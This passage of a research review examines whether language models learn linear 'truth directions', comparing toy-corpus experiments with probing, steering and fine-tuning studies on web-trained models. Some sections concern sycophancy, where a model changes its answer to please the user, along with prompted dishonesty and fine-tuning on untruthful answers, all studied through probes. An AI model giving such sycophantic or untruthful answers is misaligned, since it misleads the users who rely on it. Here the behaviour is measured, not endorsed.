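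### The experiment that is missing

No published study seems to have built agent, truth value and topic into a training corpus as independent variables and then intervened on each. The Othello experiments include interventions, but their latent variable is the state of a game board. The arithmetic and paired-fact experiments concern truthfulness, but in the synthetic models their evidence about the learned directions comes from probes and the timing of output changes.

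Jerpelea's corpus supplies another part of what such a study would need. Gemma-2-2B wrote about 102 million tokens of fairly natural text while the hidden variable moved between neighbouring values on a ring. Because Jerpelea knew both the rule for the moves and the model's word probabilities under each value, an ideal observer could calculate the exact probability of every value from the text so far. In a corpus of statements, the equivalent would be the exact probability that a source is reliable.

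Jerpelea then trained a new network with 110 million parameters on the text and fitted linear probes to the ideal observer's probabilities. The best probe identified the current value 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the ideal observer. The probes explained 49% of the variation in the ideal probabilities, but they explained 41% in a control network whose training text contained the same eight features without the ring, so most of this score did not depend on learning how the variable moves. Jerpelea planted one variable and examined the network through probes and average activations. To test whether the network uses the information the probes can read, one could replace its estimate with the estimate from another document and compare its next-word probabilities with the ideal observer's.

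## How far the results carry over to models trained on the web

Researchers cannot repeat the toy experiments exactly on a web-trained model, because nobody recorded the hidden variables behind web text. They can still derive predictions from each toy result and test them on such a model. Ravfogel and colleagues tested several predictions from their small transformer on news text and on two web-trained models, though they call the transformer a proof of concept and think it unlikely that the same mechanism operates in large models.

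### Do falsehoods cluster in real text?

Training on web text rewards a model for tracking truth, as training on the paired-fact corpus does, only if false statements tend to appear near other false ones. Ravfogel and colleagues looked for this pattern in MAVEN-FACT, a collection of 2,913 news articles in which annotators judged whether each mentioned event had happened. The annotators were certain about 71,274 mentions and judged 2.09% of these false. If false mentions were spread randomly across articles, two mentions from the same article would both be false with probability 0.0209² = 0.00044, but the actual probability was 0.0009, about twice as high. The rate of false mentions also varied 23% more between articles than it would by chance.

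These labels record whether an event happened, not whether the sentence about it is true. When a newspaper correctly reports that two ministers did not sign a treaty, the signing is labelled certainly false. An article about a cancelled summit will mention several things that did not happen, so topic alone could produce the clustering. The result shows that non-events cluster in news, but it does not show that misinformation clusters on the web. To test that, researchers would need fact-checked claims grouped by document or author.

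The clustering is also weak. After one false mention, the chance that another mention in the same article is false rises from 2.1% to about 4.3% (0.0009/0.0209). A rough calculation from these figures suggests that knowing one label reduces uncertainty about the next by about 0.0003 bits. With perfect agreement and the same rate of falsehood, the reduction would be 0.15 bits, about 500 times as much. The labels in a whole article, 24 on average, would together reduce uncertainty by more than one label does, and falsehoods are probably more clustered on a website devoted to miracle cures than in a newspaper. Even so, a toy corpus with perfect agreement greatly overstates the incentive in text like this.

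### False sentences before a true one

The toy models became less confident about a fact when a false statement came before it. Ravfogel and colleagues tested for the same effect in a web-trained model, Meta's Llama-3-8B, using CounterFact sentences about the languages people speak. They placed true or false sentences of the same kind before each one. The probability of the correct language was 4.55 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones.

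The next experiment steered the model at layer 11, where preliminary probes had worked best, by adding three times the difference between the average true and average false activations. The probability of the correct language tended to rise, which partly offset the effect of the false context. The toy model predicts this behaviour, but at least three other explanations have not been ruled out.

One alternative explanation is imitation. Language models continue patterns in their prompts, and two wrong answers form a pattern. This is only partly a rival explanation, since the model has to compare the answers with stored facts to detect that they are wrong, and it could have learned to continue such patterns because falsehoods occur together in training. Another possibility is that false sentences are improbable text, which may lower a model's confidence in whatever follows. A third possibility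 is specific to the relation chosen. A model can often predict someone's language from their name, and a sentence that pairs a Japanese name with Italian is evidence that names are a poor guide to language in this document. The model could respond to that evidence without representing truth at all.

Two controls would help to separate these explanations. False sentences about capital cities should still lower the model's confidence about languages if it tracks truth, but not if it has only stopped relying on names. Sentences that are surprising but true would test the effect of improbable text. The steering result does not distinguish between the explanations, because a direction for general confidence would also raise the probability of the answer that was already most probable. With a multiplier of three, the steering step also moves an average false statement well past the average true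 one.

Truth directions in web-trained models might track whether a statement is true or whether its source is reliable, and the paired-fact corpus cannot separate the two. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* reports a test with Llama-3.1-8B in which they differ. The researchers fitted probes to simple factual statements and applied them to exam questions, each preceded by five worked examples. The probes did almost equally well whether all five examples were correct or the last three were wrong, so they responded to the final answer and not to the reliability of the examples. The result covers only one layer, about a third of the way through the network. The paper cites earlier work in which early layers ignored false examples, so later layers may behave differently.

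### The Alpaca experiments of 2023

Joshi and colleagues tested the persona hypothesis on Alpaca, a web-trained and instruction-tuned model, before they turned to arithmetic. They fitted a linear probe to its activations on each TruthfulQA question alone, to predict whether its answer would be truthful. It reached an F1 of about 65% at layer 17, the best layer, but did no better than chance on the instruction that preceded every question. The probe beat chance in all but one of the six largest question categories, so topic cannot explain the whole result.

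Like the arithmetic probes at the equals sign, this probe has no finished statement to classify. The researchers think it probably detects the style of the question or a false assumption in it. That fits with the model inferring what kind of source it is continuing, but it also fits with some questions being harder for the model.

They also fine-tuned Alpaca on truthful or untruthful answers to 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest, which concern unrelated facts. The table shows the percentage of truthful answers.

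| Fine-tuning data | TruthfulQA, automatic judge | TruthfulQA, human judges | Other misconceptions, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0 | 31.7 | 54.2 |
| Truthful answers | 74.4 | 58.0 | 59.4 |
| Untruthful answers | 9.8 | 6.7 | 30.7 |
| TriviaQA (general trivia) | 24.4 | 15.2 | 45.3 |
| MS MARCO (search questions) | 37.8 | 21.3 | 49.2 |

General practice at answering questions did not make the model more truthful, and truthful fine-tuning also helped on categories missing from the fine-tuning data. Joshi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning switches the model to a truthful persona. But in the last column, which covers 83 misconceptions from another benchmark, truthful fine-tuning raised the score by only five points, with a margin of error of about ten. The model may have learned habits that suit TruthfulQA, where, as the researchers note, many questions contain a false assumption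 and "no" is often right. The effect of untruthful fine-tuning did carry over to the second benchmark, which is better evidence for a general switch, although it could be a switch towards popular myths.

### When the signal appears in training

The small models memorised their facts first and developed a truth direction much later. Ravfogel and colleagues looked for the same order in Pythia-6.9B, a web-trained model whose developers released copies saved during training. Each test input joined four CounterFact statements. The first three formed the context and were either all true or all false. The entropy gap in the table is how much less certain the model was about the final word after a false context than after a true one. The probe's task was to distinguish true contexts from false ones.

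| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Entropy gap | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.005 | 0.467 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.219 | 0.587 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.286 | 0.667 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.355 | 0.754 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.419 | 0.799 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.518 | 0.831 |

The two phases overlap far more than in the toy models. By step 3,000 the model had learned only a quarter of the facts, yet false contexts already made its predictions less certain. The researchers suggest that this happens because new facts keep appearing throughout a web-trained model's training, so some facts are in the later phase while others are still in the first. This is plausible, but it makes the prediction hard to refute, since a model that learned both abilities at the same time would produce a similar table. Tracking individual facts across checkpoints would be a stronger test.

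The mechanism did not carry over to Pythia. In the toy model, truth became linearly readable only after normalisation divided each activation by its length. In Pythia, Ravfogel and colleagues found that the signal built up gradually over many layers, and they found no evidence that normalisation creates it.

Larger models also carry a clearer signal. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, fitted truth probes to 20 base models from five families, using up to a million labelled statements on 37 relations. They made each false statement by swapping in an answer that is true of someone else, so that "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" became a claim about the Marine Corps. With E for one minus the AUROC and N for the number of parameters in billions, the results for the Qwen2.5 family fit

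E(N) = 0.15 × N^(−0.22)

Doubling the size therefore multiplies the error by 2^(−0.22) = 0.86, and the measured error fell from 0.18 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.056 at 72 billion. In the other families the factor ranged from 0.76 to 0.93. These figures come from a probe that reads every layer and token, so they measure how much information about truth the model contains, not the quality of a single direction. The error of a probe on one token at one layer also followed a power law. The trend may partly reflect memory, because larger models learn more facts and a probe can hardly classify a fact that the model never learned.

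### One direction or many

Each model trained from scratch learned only one relation, so we can't firmly predict from these models whether a single truth direction covers all statements. Results from web-trained models conflict, partly because researchers have varied different things.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* gives the best evidence for a common truth direction, at least in capable models. The researchers fitted probes to plain statements on six topics and tested them on negated versions of the same statements. The probes beat chance on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, on four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five in Llama-3.1-70B and on all six in its instruction-tuned version. Probes fitted to plain statements also ranked answers to exam questions better than probes fitted to the exam questions themselves. When the researchers replaced Llama-3.1-8B's weights with random ones,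 the AUROC on one topic fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58, so the signal came from training.

At the other extreme, *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) finds that probes often fail when moved between tasks and concludes that different tasks occupy separate subspaces. Poulis and colleagues point out that this second line of work probes whether the model's own answers are correct, whereas the first probes whether a statement in the prompt is true. A model could represent these two properties differently, so the two positions are less opposed than they look.

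Poulis and colleagues varied the layer, the task and the instructions. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe fitted to simple statements about cities was nearly perfect by layer 8. In layers 4 to 10, however, it almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones. At layer 7, a direction that flips with negation explained about 38% of the truth-related variance, against 9% for a direction that ignores negation. The two were level at about 33% at layer 12, and the direction that ignores negation explained more in the middle layers. This may explain why probes on Llama-3.1-8B handled negation on only four of six topics in the earlier study, which probed that model at layers 12 and 13.

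The truth direction depended on the task as much as on the layer. Truth became readable in early to middle layers for simple facts, but much later for sums and for statements that require counting cities in a list. The direction never became stable for the hardest of these tasks. Adding the question "Is the following correct?" also changed the direction, and probes fitted without the question transferred poorly to prompts that contained it. This is consistent with the toy experiments, because the truth signal in the paired-fact models was strongest where the next token depended on truth, and a question about correctness creates that dependence.

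Ying and colleagues argue that a general truth direction may exist even when a probe fails to transfer, because the data used to fit the probe may not have isolated it. They worked mainly with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and assembled true and false statements of five types, which were definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Probes fitted to any one type transferred well to the other four. The same probes failed on cases where the model changed its answer to please the user, with an AUROC of about 0.55, but a probe fitted on all the datasets together did well on each of them. After removing the general directions from the activations, the researchers still found others that worked in one domain and were close to chance elsewhere. They conclude that general and specific directions coexist.

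One of their datasets is close to a conflict case. The prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, so the user expects falsehoods, and the researchers label true statements as lies. A probe for literal truth should therefore score close to 0, and a probe for meeting the user's expectation close to 1. The factual probes again scored about 0.55, so they followed neither consistently. The probe fitted on all the datasets used labels that agree with literal truth in the factual datasets and reverse it in this one, so a direction that fits all of these labels cannot represent literal truth alone.

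Domain-specific directions steered the model better than the general one. Ying and colleagues measured how much each direction raised the log-probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one on 1,024 factual questions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average change was +0.05 for domain-specific directions and −0.07 for the general one. These effects are small, equivalent to raising the odds of the right answer by 5% and lowering them by 7%. The factual questions also gave the specific directions an advantage, because many of them came from factual data, while the general direction mixed facts with sycophancy. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a sum of specific ones, readable by a probe but not used by the model.

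They also compared models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. Factual probes detected sycophantic answers with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the respective chat versions. None of the toy experiments includes post-training. Even a complete account of how truth directions arise from a corpus would therefore describe base models rather than the post-trained models most people use, whose truth directions have moved.

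*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) argues that truth representations depend on how closely a statement resembles familiar text. This would be consistent with the frequency confound in the paired-fact corpus.

### The style of a source and the soundness of its numbers

In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested whether models weigh what a source says or only how it sounds. Each prompt shows a workplace chat in which four sources disagree about a quantity, such as the share of customers a company keeps. One source describes a plausible method and backs it with either valid or impossible statistics. In one example, the 95% confidence interval is 0.06 percentage points wide for a sample of 2,400, when a width of three or four points would be normal.

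All six models almost always identified the flaw when asked to review this claim on its own, but they largely ignored it in the group chat. Across the three subject areas, impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones when no other source agreed. Telling the models exactly what to check made some of them more sceptical of both impossible and valid statistics.

Pradhan and Goley then fitted difference-of-means probes to two open models with 32 billion parameters, using the layer 8 activations at the last token of the prompt. They fitted each probe on one subject area and tested it on another.

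| What the probe separates | Qwen 32B | OLMo 3.1 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Sound from unsuitable methodology, in the group chat | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Valid from impossible statistics, in the group chat | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Valid from impossible statistics, claim shown alone | 0.87 | 0.88 |

The last row can mislead because it counts a probe that ranks everything backwards as a success, and several probes did so between subject areas. So the models had no single direction for valid numbers, even when the claim stood alone. The failure in the chat may also depend on the probe's position. A probe at the end of a conversation with four sources could miss a signal that is still readable at the numbers, just as a probe at the end of the first statement missed most of the truth signal in the one-layer toy models.

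These experiments concern statistical plausibility, not stored facts, so they do not rule out truth directions. They show that a web-trained model can have a transferable direction for whether a source is presented credibly without having one for whether its content is sound. If researchers had labelled the well-presented sources "true" and the badly presented ones "false", the probe would have transferred between subjects and appeared to have found a truth direction.

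### What separates the toy corpora from the web

A richer synthetic corpus could close some of the differences between the toys and the web, though not all of them.

A model trained on the web has to infer who is speaking from style, subject and earlier claims. A program that generates a training corpus could reproduce this by giving each source its own style and reliability, leaving out the names and producing longer documents. A language model could also write the text under the control of a hidden variable, as Jerpelea did, which would make it more natural while keeping the exact probabilities computable. This difference between the corpus and the web looks fixable, although no list of invented styles will match the web's variety.

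A program could generate the corpus that Ravfogel and colleagues propose, in which several relations share one truth bit, with little extra effort. The 37 relations that Wu and Wei drew from Wikidata would be a good starting point, with invented names replacing the real ones. This is probably the most useful extension, since it would show whether a shared truth bit produces one truth direction or many.

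**Entailment.** If a town lies in a region and the region lies in a country, the town lies in that country, and nobody is both alive and dead. A program that generates a synthetic corpus can apply such rules to its table of facts and print the consequences. Whoever writes the program would also have to decide how far an unreliable source's errors spread, for example whether someone who puts a town in the wrong country also gets its currency wrong. Such rules can cover geography or family trees, but ordinary text relies on a great deal of background knowledge that nobody can write down as rules, so a synthetic corpus can reproduce only some of the entailments in web text.

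**Patterned errors.** Errors on the web fall somewhere between fully random and fully consistent. Krestnikov built two corrupted versions of Wikipedia paragraphs that mark these extremes. One replaces each name with a random name of the same type, and the other applies a fixed mapping, so that France always becomes Japan and Paris always becomes Tokyo. In another experiment, he trained very small models on mathematical problems with between one and ten competing false rules. The correct solution's share of the probability was 47.9% with one rule, 47.8% with two and 38.7% with ten, so splitting the errors among more rules gave the truth no advantage. Part of the decline comes from the measure, which includes more wrong strings when there are more rules. A program can reproduce any pattern of errors, but researchers have not measured the pattern on the web.

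On the web, a myth can appear more often than its correction. A program that generates a synthetic corpus could reproduce this by making the false answer more common on some subjects and having only a reliable minority of sources give the right one. A model trained on that corpus could then prefer the truth only if something other than frequency marked the minority, such as a record of being right on subjects where most sources agree. The corpus designers would have to supply this marker, so no synthetic corpus can show whether the web contains one.

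### Existence proofs, or only what the researchers put in

The argument for toy models is that one example is enough to prove that something is possible. The paired-fact models show that predicting the next token can produce a linear truth signal without truth labels or words that give the answer away. Several of their features were not designed in, including the long delay between memorisation and the truth signal, and the signal's tendency to appear after a statement has ended. With fixed attention, a truth direction emerged even from a corpus that contained no falsehoods.

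One reason to doubt that the results carry over is that the researchers wrote the agreement between neighbouring statements into the program that generated the text, and training rewards a model for inferring any hidden bit that helps predict the next token. If the bit had selected between two arbitrary tables of attributes, training would have rewarded the model similarly for inferring it. On this view, the experiments are about useful hidden variables in general, and they involve truth only because the researchers labelled one of the tables "true". The toy experiments also cannot show that web text provides a comparable reward, and the news data suggest that the reward is tiny in some kinds of text.

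The objection is right about what large models do. Ravfogel and colleagues largely accept it, since they claim to have found one possible mechanism and probably not the only one. It is a weaker objection to testing methods on toy models. If a probe detects reliability instead of truth in a corpus with two speakers and four facts, researchers have little reason to trust it on a model trained on the web, whatever mechanism that model uses.

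The table compares the main toy results with the evidence from web-trained models.

| Toy finding | Prediction for a web-trained model or its training text | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking truth pays when neighbouring statements are true or false together | False statements cluster within documents | Weak: events that did not happen share a news article about twice as often as chance, but this does not measure misinformation |
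| A false statement lowers confidence in the next fact | False context makes correct answers less probable | Holds in Llama-3-8B (4.55-fold), though imitation or improbable text could explain it |
| Models memorise facts first and separate true from false later | Training checkpoints show the same order | Holds only loosely in Pythia-6.9B, where both rise together |
| Normalisation makes truth linearly readable | The signal appears at normalisation | Not found in Pythia-6.9B, where it builds up over many layers |
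| Models group agents that behave alike | The question alone predicts whether the answer will be truthful, and fine-tuning on some topics changes others | Holds for Alpaca on TruthfulQA, with little gain in truthfulness on a second benchmark |
| Truth value and source reliability share one signal in the paired-fact corpus | Earlier false statements shift a truth probe | Not found in Llama-3.1-8B at the layer tested |
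| A single relation produces one truth direction | One direction covers many relations if they share a truth bit | Mixed: general and specific directions coexist and change with layer, task, instructions and post-training |
| Models do not filter out most consistent errors | Truth directions work less well on popular myths than on careless mistakes | No direct comparison seems to exist |
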